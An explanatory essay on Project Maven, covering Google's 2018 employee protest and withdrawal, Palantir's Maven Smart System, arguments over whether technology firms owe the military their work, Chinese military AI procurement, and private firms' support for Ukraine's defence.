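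Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist at Google Cloud, wrote in the same exchange that journalists might conclude Google was secretly building AI weapons, "or AI technologies to enable weapons", and urged colleagues to protect the company's image. Black warned that the news would get out anyway and suggested that Google release it on its own terms, but the company never did.

Many employees learned of the project in late February 2018, when a message about it spread on an internal mailing list. Conger and Cameron made it public in March. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, then told a staff meeting that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, well below the figure in the emails.

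### The letter and the resignations

The employees who objected wrote an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which opens, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt an enforceable policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The Washington Times (2018) counted more than 3,100 signatures in early April. By mid-May there were nearly 4,000, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reports more than 4,000.

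The signatories objected to Maven on moral and commercial grounds. They thought it unacceptable to help the US government with surveillance that could end in killing, and the Software Ethics Casebook quotes their statement that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology to third parties. They also warned that Maven would irreparably damage Google's brand, because billions of people trust the company with their private lives. They expected the reply that Microsoft and Amazon were also doing military work, and wrote that this did not make it any less risky for Google, given its history and its motto, "Don't Be Evil" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018).

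About a dozen employees resigned in protest, according to Gizmodo (2018). Some believed that people, not algorithms, should do work that could lead to a death, and some that Google should do no military work at all. Several were at least as angry about how the company had handled the matter, because executives had promised an ethics policy within weeks and had not produced one. Academics published a letter of support, which Casilli (2018) reproduces in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing*.

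Google replied that the technology would save lives and spare people tedious work. It held meetings where both supporters and opponents of the project spoke. The company could also say that TensorFlow was free, so the military could keep using it whatever Google did.

The signatories were largely right about where the project was heading. In 2018 officials said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. Work later told Manson that the aim had always been autonomy, including a system that could find targets and match them with weapons, and Manson believes the evidence for that intention is strong. Google's description may have been accurate of its own pilot, but it gave little indication of the programme's wider aims.

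### How many AI professionals agreed

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so fewer than one in twenty signed the petition. The rest did not necessarily approve, since many people who dislike a policy won't sign one against their employer.

The best evidence on the wider profession is a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published as *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). Between March and May 2020, the researchers emailed about 4,000 randomly sampled people with AI skills who worked at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas, and 160 answered. The main question was how respondents generally felt about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding. Of the 140 who answered it, 38% were positive, nearly 40% neutral and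 under a quarter negative, with only 7% extremely negative.

Respondents' willingness to work on a Pentagon contract depended heavily on the type of project. Aiken and colleagues described one of five hypothetical contracts to each respondent and asked how willing they would be to work on it.

| Imaginary contract | Respondents | Willing to work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | 21 | 86% |
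| Predicting extreme weather for global disaster relief, with allies | 26 | 81% |
| Augmented-reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in combat | 19 | 42% |

From a list of drawbacks to Pentagon work, respondents most often chose discomfort with how the military would use their work. Those who read about a battlefield project most often said they would avoid working on it. Very few respondents considered resigning or protesting in public, whichever project they read about.

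The 42% is eight people out of 19, so the true figure could easily lie anywhere between 20% and 65%. Non-response is a bigger problem, since 96% of those contacted did not reply. Aiken and colleagues tried an invitation that did not mention national security, and it made no visible difference to the response rate, but they accept that people who replied may hold different views from those who didn't.

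With that caution, the survey suggests that the letter's demand for a permanent ban on warfare technology was a minority position. Unease about projects close to combat, such as Maven, was probably much more common. The survey also came two years after the protest, and some people may have changed their minds in between.

### Google's exit and its 2018 principles

On 1 June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the Project Maven contract when it ended in March 2019. Six days later Pichai published AI principles in which Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The weapons clause also covered other technology whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help to do so. The principles did not settle whether software that labels drone video fits that description, which Google and its critics had been arguing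 about all spring.

Google had not promised to stop working for the military. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that the company was still exploring military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training and health care. In October 2018, however, Google dropped out of the competition for the JEDI contract, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications. Microsoft employees asked their company to withdraw too, but it refused and won the contract a year later.

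Google's break with Project Maven was less complete than the announcement suggested. Walker's email said another company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended. Kraus writes that the Maven team then kept using them while a different firm maintained them. That lasted until early 2020, when Apple bought the firm and stopped the work. The Intercept (2019) linked the project to Anduril, a defence start-up, within weeks of Google's departure.

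### How Palantir's Maven Smart System works

Google was leaving and Cukor still needed the map display, so he went to Palantir, whose data software had been popular with American forces in Afghanistan. Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse the data, not only display it. Over about six months it built a pilot in competition with other firms, some of which dropped out. People accused Cukor of favouring Palantir, which he denied, and as far as Manson knows nobody upheld the complaint. The pilot became the Maven Smart System, a much larger product than the one Google's employees had protested against.

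CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the system works, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Maven gathers data previously held on separate machines, such as drone and satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, was feeding it 179 data sources in 2024. Recognition models descended directly from the 2017 software find possible targets and put yellow boxes around them for a person to check. The user selects a target, and the system proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Large language models now answer users' questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

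Project Maven has grown from a program that labelled video into a decision-support system that covers almost every step from finding a target to hitting it. The system appears to make this process faster. CSET studied a series of exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop it. In those exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

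It is less certain whether the judgments are as good. CSIS writes that the system speeds up targeting without loss of rigour, but gives evidence only for the speed. One officer told Manson about approving the algorithm's suggestions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." When Manson studied the process in 2023 and 2024, software had taken over three of the six decisions that people had traditionally made and reduced the person to a supervisor in a fourth, although people still made the final decision to strike.

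The Pentagon has adopted the system quickly. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region or field, as Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. A year later the system had more than 20,000 users and the contract's ceiling had passed $1 billion. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. NATO bought its own version in 2025, which became fully operational on 22 June 2026, according to Rozouvan (2026) in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

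Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in March 2026 that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record by the end of September, a deadline DefenseScoop (2026) called ambitious. The Pentagon has asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in the 2027 budget. The department's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). When the Pentagon appointed a new director to build Maven further into command and control, some of DefenseScoop's sources inside the department questioned the system's early effects (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026).

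### The end of the weapons pledge

Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote at the time that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not rule out any particular product.

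In 2026, about 1,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's agreement to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, but this time Google went ahead. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, gave Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2026) some of the reasons employees had lost influence, in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. After 2018, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise, and layoffs across the industry have made engineers easier to replace. By then, Google could also point out that several competitors had accepted similar terms.

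Google's voluntary pledge lasted less than seven years. The company could withdraw it without anyone else's approval, much as the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons.

### Was it pointless to refuse?

Critics of the protest often say it changed nothing because someone else would have done the work. They are right that the system would have existed anyway. The Pentagon had the money and several willing suppliers, and Amazon had already competed for the original contract. Maven's software spread to more than 60 sites during 2018, the year of the protest.

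But a refusal can also delay a system or change its cost and quality. As an invented example, suppose the military would use a system for ten years. If the first firm refuses, there is a 5% chance that nobody else builds it, and otherwise a replacement arrives six months late. On average, the refusal removes 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.975 years of use, or about a tenth of the total. An opponent of the system would count that as a tenth of the harm avoided, and a supporter as a tenth of the benefit lost. In Maven's case, the chance that nobody else would build it was probably close to zero, so any loss of use would come from the delay.

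Nobody has measured how long Google's departure delayed Maven, but the delay seems to have been short. Google gave nine months' notice, its algorithms stayed in use after its contract ended, and Palantir had a pilot display within about six months. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven's help, killed ten civilians. One member of the Maven team blames Google's resistance for the deaths, writing that the ten would have lived if AI had reached the drones' cameras sooner. This is possible, because the Air Force's review found that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, and software for detecting people might have detected the child. But the operators had also mistaken an aid worker for a terrorist, and an object detector would not have corrected that. The claim also holds only if Google's departure delayed the software by years,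 which the record does not support.

The effects on cost and quality are harder to judge. Cukor considered Google the best company in the world for the job, which suggests some loss of quality. But Palantir knew military data far better, and may well have built a better display than Google would have. Losing a bidder normally weakens the buyer's position on price, although Manson heard that Palantir earned little from Maven at first.

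The clearest effect of the protests was to make Palantir more powerful. Its business with the Pentagon had been fading, and one Maven veteran told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". The protesters thus helped to replace Google, which had doubts about military work, with a supplier that did not share them. This is a serious setback for anyone who wants technology firms to restrain the military from inside.

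Supporters of military work who call Google's refusal to renew its Project Maven contract both futile and dangerous have to explain how it can be both. If Google was easy to replace, its refusal did little damage to the country's defence, and if it was not, its employees had real power to stop military work.

This still leaves open what the employees themselves should have done. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a very similar case, in which George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them and knows that a more enthusiastic chemist will take it if he declines. If only consequences mattered, George should accept the job and work slowly. Williams thought this reasoning left out people's special responsibility for what they do themselves, as distinct from what others do after they refuse. The signatories meant something close to this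 when they wrote about outsourcing moral responsibility.

Their argument holds for anyone who believes the work is wrong, even if someone else would do it instead, just as a thief is still guilty if another thief would have stolen the same thing. But it does not help anyone decide whether the work is wrong. An engineer who thinks Maven protects soldiers and civilians could use the same reasoning to conclude that she ought to build it herself, even if someone else would.

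## Palantir's case that technology firms should serve the military

Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System after Google left, has also published the fullest argument that other technology firms should do such work. Its chief executive and co-founder, Alexander Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska, set it out in a book in February 2025. Karp and Zamiska, in *The Technological Republic*, write that Silicon Valley's "engineering elite" has an "affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". In April 2026 the company posted a 22-point summary on X, Palantir's *The Technological Republic, in brief* (2026), which begins by calling this obligation a "moral debt". The argument has five steps:

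1. Free societies need hard power, meaning military force, because moral appeal alone will not protect them.
2. In this century, hard power will depend on software, above all AI.
3. The engineers best able to write that software work for private technology firms, and many of them refuse to work for the military.
4. Those firms owe their success to the American state.
5. They therefore have a duty to help defend the country.

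Karp and Zamiska add that hostile states will build AI weapons whatever the United States does, which makes the duty urgent.

If the first three steps are true, the country would be safer with the firms' help. The fourth step is needed to show that the firms owe the country that help. Without it, the argument shows only that the work is useful and that the government should pay for it, which many people who deny that the firms owe a debt would accept.

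### Hard power and software

The case for deterrence supports the first step, at least for a democracy with a dangerous neighbour. But Karp and Zamiska go further and want the United States and its allies to remain "as dominant in this century as they were in the last". They credit American military supremacy with helping to prevent war between great powers for "nearly a century". The Second World War ended only 80 years before the book came out, and American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s. Nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union had from 1949, may explain as much of the peace as American supremacy does. Dominance is also harder to justify than deterrence, because a rival may reasonably see it as a threat.

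On the second step, Karp and Zamiska predict that aircraft carriers and fighter jets will become accessories to software, and that swarms of cheap drones will soon find and kill enemies. They complain that the Pentagon requested only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, or 0.2% of its proposed budget. That complaint quickly became outdated, as the Pentagon wants $2.3 billion for Maven and one related system alone for 2027.

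Software clearly matters more in war than it used to, but Karp and Zamiska go too far when they say the atomic age is ending. Nuclear weapons deter because a government can be nearly certain that a nuclear war would destroy its cities, and no drone swarm or targeting program threatens comparable destruction. Good software doesn't guarantee victory. Econlib retells one of the book's examples, in which American forces in Afghanistan used Palantir's software in 2012 to predict where roadside bombs would be. That may well have saved lives, but the Taliban still retook the country in 2021.

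### Engineers who would rather build apps

Business now pays for about three-quarters of American research and development, so the third step is probably right about where the engineers work. As evidence that these engineers are reluctant to do military work, Karp and Zamiska cite the Google protest over Maven, a 2019 protest at Microsoft over headsets for soldiers, and OpenAI's early ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models.

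These examples were out of date when the book appeared. Microsoft had kept its contract despite the protest, OpenAI had dropped its ban in January 2024, and Google removed its pledge on weapons in the month of publication. In CSET's 2020 survey of AI professionals, under a quarter felt negative about Pentagon-funded work. The book acknowledges "pockets of support" for defence work, but by 2025 all the largest American AI developers were willing to do some of it, and the main dispute since then has been about the terms.

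Karp and Zamiska also treat consumer technology as a waste of talent, but much of what the military now wants came out of consumer markets. Nvidia first designed its graphics chips for video games, and most large AI models are now trained on them. Cheap drones rely on cameras, batteries and sensors that smartphone makers made cheaper. If the industry had spent the past 30 years on Pentagon requirements, it might have less to offer the military today.

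### Whether the firms owe a debt

The history behind the fourth step is accurate. Silicon Valley's early companies depended heavily on military orders. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division helped make the first personal computers possible, built reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites, and for a time Santa Clara County produced all the US Navy's ballistic missiles. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded forerunners of the internet.

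It is harder to show that this history creates a debt. The philosopher A. John Simmons examined gratitude as a basis for duties to the state in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). He argued that a person owes gratitude only when someone has deliberately made a special effort or sacrifice to help them, and not for the helper's own ends. The Navy bought missiles because it needed them, and the benefit to software companies founded decades later was largely a side effect.

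Some of the state's help was meant to benefit the whole public. Karp and Zamiska describe a letter of November 1944 in which President Franklin Roosevelt asked how wartime science could serve public health and national welfare in peacetime. If that help created a debt, drug companies, farmers and airline passengers share it, and few people think these groups owe the state weapons. Technology firms would also owe a debt abroad, since a British scientist invented the World Wide Web at CERN, the European physics laboratory.

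The firms may also have already given the country much of what they owe it for its support. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy*, which calls the authors' aim of realigning Silicon Valley with the country admirable, describes a tacit bargain in which society left some clever eccentrics alone and received extraordinary technologies in return. The firms pay taxes too, although several have shifted profits abroad to pay less. If they still owe the country something, paying the tax they avoided is a more obvious first step than building targeting software.

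Even someone who really owes gratitude usually has some choice about how to show it. A person who went to university on a state scholarship may owe the state thanks, and perhaps help in an emergency, but does not have to take whatever job an official picks. A. D. M. Walker, who defended the argument from gratitude in 1988, thought gratitude mainly required people not to act against their benefactor's interests. On that view, a technology firm would not have to supply its country's military, though it might have to refuse to arm the country's enemies.

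Karp and Zamiska's better argument is about fairness. They write that reluctant engineers live safely under the American "security umbrella" while bearing "none of its costs". Robert Nozick objected to arguments of this kind that people cannot put you in their debt by giving you something you never asked for, such as entertainment over a neighbourhood loudspeaker. George Klosko replied that defence is different, because everyone needs it and nobody can be excluded from it. Klosko's reply seems right, and it means that people who live under the umbrella owe a fair share of its cost.

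Engineers already pay a share of the cost of defence through taxes, and a larger one than most people because their incomes are high, but they don't share the danger. Palantir's summary suggests that the country should consider giving up its all-volunteer force so that everyone shares the risk of the next war. A software contract would not spread that risk as a draft would, because writing a targeting program brings an engineer in California no closer to the front. The firm also makes a profit. Payment alone does not disprove a duty, since soldiers are paid too, but if firms owed the state this work, they would need to justify charging a full commercial margin for it.

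### Which government and which wars

Even if firms have a duty to help defend the nation, governments change, and some of what they order has little to do with defence. Palantir answers that the country should build a better rifle for any Marine who wants one, "and the same goes for software". In its view, the country can go on debating whether to fight abroad but should equip the people it has already sent.

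The argument for equipping soldiers well is the strongest part of Palantir's case. Soldiers rarely choose their wars, and poor equipment can kill them without ending a bad war any sooner. Supplying them also fits the principle of civilian control. But Pentagon officials, rather than Marines, order targeting systems, and they may want them for a war that does not yet exist and that better software would make easier to start.

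The idea of national service can cover more than military work. Palantir has worked for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) since 2011. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* that the company won a $30 million no-bid contract in 2025 for a platform that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations. Thirteen former employees published a letter that year criticising Palantir's work with the Trump administration. The company has since accepted a contract worth up to $1 billion with ICE's parent department, according to The Nation (2026). Karp argues that the software makes its users comply with constitutional limits on searches, so ICE's critics should want more of it. That may be true of how officials handle data, but it doesn't address objections to the deportations themselves.

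Karp and Zamiska also give firms a reason to refuse some government work. They say the modern protection of individual rights against "state encroachment" took shape in the West, and they present it as part of what the West has to defend. An engineer who shares that value could refuse on those grounds to build a tool for mass domestic surveillance.

Other parts of the authors' "national project" are open to dispute. Palantir's summary calls some cultures "regressive and harmful" and attacks "hollow pluralism". DW's *Palantir* (2026) reports that Cas Mudde, a Dutch scholar of populism, called the summary "Technofascism pure!" and urged Europe to stop working with the company. Mudde's label does not refute the argument for defence work, but a reader can accept a duty to protect the country without accepting Palantir's account of what the country stands for.

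Democracies usually make a contested moral duty binding by passing a law. Congress did this in 1950 with the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to make companies put defence orders first. A legislature can debate the limits of such a power and courts can enforce them, but neither safeguard applies to a chief executive's view of what other firms owe.

A general duty to help with defence also would not settle which weapons a firm should build. President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, although the United States had a working programme. The Soviet Union went on to expand its own in secret. This was a serious danger, but few people now think American scientists should have matched it. The United States had other means of deterrence, and biological weapons were hard to control.

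Karp accepts some limits of this kind. In an earlier newspaper essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) called worries about AI in weapons "not unjustified" and asked for rules on how far AI programs can connect themselves to power grids and defence networks. In an extract from the book printed by Semafor, Karp and Zamiska reject the physicist Percy Bridgman's view that science involves no sin and no morals, and complain that young programmers never ask what they ought to build and for what purpose. This criticism can apply equally to their own side. But some of the Google employees who opposed Maven had asked that question and reached a different answer from Karp's.

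### What the Chinese military is asking for

The warning about rivals is mostly about China. In *America's Discontent with Democracy*, a mixed review, Dessauer (2025), a professor who teaches national security law, wanted to know which Chinese actions should alarm readers. Researchers at CSET have since provided some detail by collecting public documents in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, requests or buys technology.

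McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutions with military ties still dominate, making up 11 of the 15 biggest winners. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. One of these, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

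The sums are small. The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 each. The number of notices published between May and December rose about 20%, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. McFaul and colleagues give 16%, which doesn't match their own counts. These figures exclude classified contracts, so the true total is higher, though nobody outside China knows by how much.

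*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 PLA requests to suppliers from the same two years. The PLA asked for software to help choose targets, to detect American ships and submarines, to predict political unrest abroad, and to generate and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver, which suggests that the PLA is trying many cheap prototypes to see what works. In CSET's earlier sample of 343 contracts from 2020, command and targeting software was among the least common purchases. The PLA's interest in it has probably grown, although requests and contracts are not directly comparable.

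China is pursuing military AI, as Karp and Zamiska say, but the documents Probasco and colleagues studied don't show how well it is succeeding. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, and could not tell which projects produced anything that worked or that the PLA adopted.

The studies give less support to the idea that American firms must recognise a moral debt. McFaul and colleagues explain that Chinese companies bid for even tiny military contracts because these can lead to subsidies, more lucrative private deals and a better reputation. If China is drawing in commercial firms with money, the United States can do the same. Probasco and colleagues warn that having the best AI companies does not mean the American military will adopt AI faster than China's. They want the Pentagon to improve how it buys technology, and Dessauer credits the book's criticism of military purchasing.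 If slow purchasing is the main obstacle, reminding engineers of their obligations will not remove it.

### Whether "they will build it anyway" feeds a race

Karp and Zamiska write that America's adversaries will develop battlefield software "whether or not we do". This is partly wrong. Probasco and colleagues found that many Chinese requests aimed to offset American strengths at sea and in space, so what China builds depends on what the United States already has. But the ships, submarines and satellites that worry China's military would still be there if an American software company turned down a contract. A refusal by a few firms would hardly slow China's programme, so Karp and Zamiska are probably right on this narrower point.

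Critics worry more about what happens when both governments reason this way. Each can cite the other's programme as proof that it has no choice, as in the security dilemma. The Nation (2025) accuses Karp of supporting a new global technological arms race and adds that earlier predictions of permanent American nuclear superiority were wishful thinking. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. Karp himself wrote in 2023 that the race "has begun".

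Karp's essay ends with Albert Einstein's 1939 letter urging Roosevelt to look into building an atomic bomb. Einstein and the physicists who worked on the letter feared that Germany would build one first. Their fear was reasonable, but by late 1944 some Manhattan Project scientists could see that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States dropped the bomb on Japan. Anyone who builds weapons because a rival is building them should therefore keep checking what the rival is doing. In China's case, this means following evidence like CSET's and being ready to slow down if it changes.

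Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes on military AI, argued in 2021 that spending on it was still too low to count as an arms race. He worried more that each side would cut testing short for fear of fielding a system second. Probasco and colleagues warn that if Chinese commanders rely on software to interpret American behaviour, a software error could turn a crisis into a war. They recommend that the United States invest in countermeasures and talk to China about responsible use, though they doubt that the two governments will make binding commitments. A modest understanding is possible, since Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

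### More modest arguments for the same work

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and its vice-chair was Robert Work, who had set up Project Maven. In its 2021 final report, the commission also warned that China could overtake the United States, but it gave most of the responsibility for responding to the government. It called for far more public money for AI research, an academy to train technical staff for government, and a military ready to use AI widely by 2025. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans could authorise a nuclear launch.

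The commission's argument depends on only the first three of Karp and Zamiska's five steps. It does not depend on what anyone owes for research done in the 1950s, and it leaves companies free to decline military work. But the commission's members also had interests at stake. They included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, all of which sell or hope to sell cloud services to the government. Schmidt has since invested in military technology, and his praise appears on the cover of Karp and Zamiska's book.

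Other executives have argued mainly that refusing would do harm. Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, said in October 2018 that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. That is plausible if nearly all of them refuse, but much less so if only one does and its competitors are eager to replace it, as happened with Maven. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that month that the people who defend the country should have its best technology, but that the company would speak up about ethical problems and help employees who objected move to other work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies need powerful AI for their defence but should not use it in ways that undermine democracy itself.

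According to Quillette (2025), Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir with Karp, made the harsher argument that Google was one of many companies whose "extreme strain of parochialism" weakened the United States in its contest for primacy. Quillette's reviewer thinks Karp and Zamiska extend this into a "compelling case" for the software industry to renew its commitment to the nation. The case gives engineers a compelling reason to take military threats seriously, but it does not show that a firm that has considered those threats must accept the Pentagon's work, let alone accept it on any terms.

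### What Palantir stands to gain

Karp and Zamiska profit if governments take their advice. Palantir's early money came from In-Q-Tel, in effect the CIA's venture capital firm, according to London Review of Books' *Collective Property, Private Control*. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $2.3 billion, nearly double that of a year earlier, according to Gerut (2026) in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*. The breakdown below is based on figures in 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the company's earnings call.

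| Palantir's customers, July to September 2026 | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US government | $953 million | 41% |
| Other governments | $192 million | 8% |
| US companies | $984 million | 43% |
| Other companies | $184 million | 8% |

Palantir earned more from American companies than from the American government for the first time, according to *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026). Palantir would therefore survive without the Pentagon, but about half of its income still comes from governments, including civilian agencies as well as armed forces.

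Karp admitted in 2023 that Palantir "has a stake in this debate", and added that its interests and the country's are "fundamentally aligned". The book's call for other technology firms to serve the military can serve Palantir's interest, because the developers of large AI models are often its suppliers as well as its competitors. Anthropic's models reached classified networks inside Palantir's software, and the more developers agree to military use, the better the models Palantir can offer. Palantir also gains if voters and officials come to believe that wars will depend on software. However, it can also benefit when rivals refuse military work, and it gained enormously when Google left Maven.

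None of this makes the argument wrong. Readers can judge whether gratitude creates a duty without trusting Karp, but claims about how well the software works, or how far ahead a rival is, need evidence from people who don't sell it. Even Robbins, a friendly reviewer, writes in *The Technological Republic (Review)* that the book builds towards the conclusion that Palantir is the answer to the world's problems.

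Palantir's interests can also diverge from the country's in ordinary ways. As the Maven Smart System becomes a permanent programme, the United States would benefit from being able to switch to a cheaper or better supplier later, while Palantir would benefit from making a switch difficult.

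## Private technology in Ukraine's defence

Supporters of military work by technology firms cite Ukraine more often than any other case. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine was a democracy with a clear right to defend itself, and private companies helped it within days. But Ukraine came to depend so heavily on one of them, Elon Musk's SpaceX, that decisions made in the United States could disrupt its battles.

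### What the firms supplied

About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's army used. Two days later Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Musk for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and Musk switched it on within hours. Starlink's satellites fly low enough to carry live video with little delay, and a soldier can set up a terminal in minutes. Ukrainian units use it to talk to each other, to send drone footage to artillery crews and to steer some drones. By early 2025 these units had roughly 50,000 terminals.

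Microsoft and Amazon helped Ukraine move state data out of reach of Russian missiles. Ukrainian law had kept most government data on servers inside the country until parliament changed it a week before the invasion. Amazon then sent in suitcase-sized storage devices, which officials used to copy property, tax and population registers to data centres abroad. Amazon says it had saved more than 10 million gigabytes by the end of 2022. Microsoft, which also helped to block Russian cyberattacks, valued its own aid at more than $400 million by then. Both figures come from the vendors, but the Ukrainian state visibly kept paying pensions and collecting taxes. The protection was incomplete, however, and a cyberattack in December 2024 took the justice ministry's registers offline for weeks.

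Palantir gave Ukraine software that combines satellite images, drone video and reports from the ground, and helps officers choose targets. Ukrainian agencies have also used it to document war crimes and plan mine clearance. Karp said in early 2023 that Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, but nobody outside the company appears to have tested that claim. Ukraine also has its own battlefield map, Delta, which volunteers and the defence ministry developed and the ministry extended to all its forces in 2025. So even if Palantir's software is excellent, Ukraine would still have had a digital map if the company had refused to supply it.

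Most of Ukraine's drones came from domestic firms, many of which did not exist before the war. The defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. These firms rely heavily on Chinese parts, and Ukrainian soldiers still use large numbers of camera drones from the Chinese company DJI, which stopped selling to Ukraine and Russia in April 2022.

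American drones did worse. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that many were expensive, prone to faults and easy to jam. In 2025 it reported that Ukraine's security service had stopped using one of Anduril's attack drones because it kept crashing or missing its targets. Anduril replied that failures are part of development. That is fair, but Ukrainian firms were developing their drones at the same front, usually much more cheaply.

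### How much the drones have achieved

Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, estimated in January 2026 that drones cause 70% to 80% of deaths and injuries on both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). The Kyiv Independent gives about 80% for small drones alone. RUSI's *Europe and Ukraine* quotes Jack Watling, an analyst at that British defence institute, saying that drones caused two-thirds of Russia's losses of tanks, vehicles and other equipment in one year.

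Ukrainian officials say their drones hit more than 800,000 targets in 2025, or 80% of everything their forces destroyed, as Osborne reports in *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*. Units must film their hits to get credit, which makes hits harder to invent, but they also earn points towards more equipment, which gives them a reason to overcount. Latvia's estimate is not wholly impartial either, because Latvia supports Ukraine and helps lead a group of countries that buy drones for it. Still, these sources agree closely enough that the drones' importance is not in serious doubt.

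Drones' share of casualties does not measure their effect on the war, because other weapons would have caused some of those casualties anyway. Suppose that drones cause 80 of every 100 casualties and artillery causes the other 20, but that without drones artillery would have caused 50. Drones then added 50 casualties. Ukraine has often been short of shells, so drones partly replaced weapons that it would otherwise have used.

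Russia has drones too, and the Latvian service thinks they make a strategic breakthrough less likely for either side. That suits Ukraine better than Russia, because a defender gains when nobody can advance. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia's advances largely stalled in 2026 and gives Ukrainian drones much of the credit. Cheap drones therefore seem to be good at denial, in the sense used in the deterrence argument.

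Drones are less effective at long range. A RUSI study found that about 10% of attacking drones reach their targets in Russia even when they saturate or break through the air defences, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. They may still be good value. If each drone cost $50,000, a hit would cost about $500,000, less than most cruise missiles.

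### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

In a biography of Musk published in September 2023, Walter Isaacson wrote that in 2022 Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink near the Crimean coast as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet there. Isaacson wrote that the drones then washed ashore harmlessly.

Musk replied that there had been nothing to turn off, because SpaceX had never activated the service there. He said Ukraine had made an emergency request for coverage as far as the port of Sevastopol, and he had refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected the story, saying that the Ukrainians had thought coverage extended to Crimea and that Musk had declined to extend it. American sanctions on Crimea gave SpaceX a further reason not to provide service without government approval.

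The better-supported version is that Musk refused to expand the service. People still often repeat the original story, and some confuse it with a more serious episode from the same autumn.

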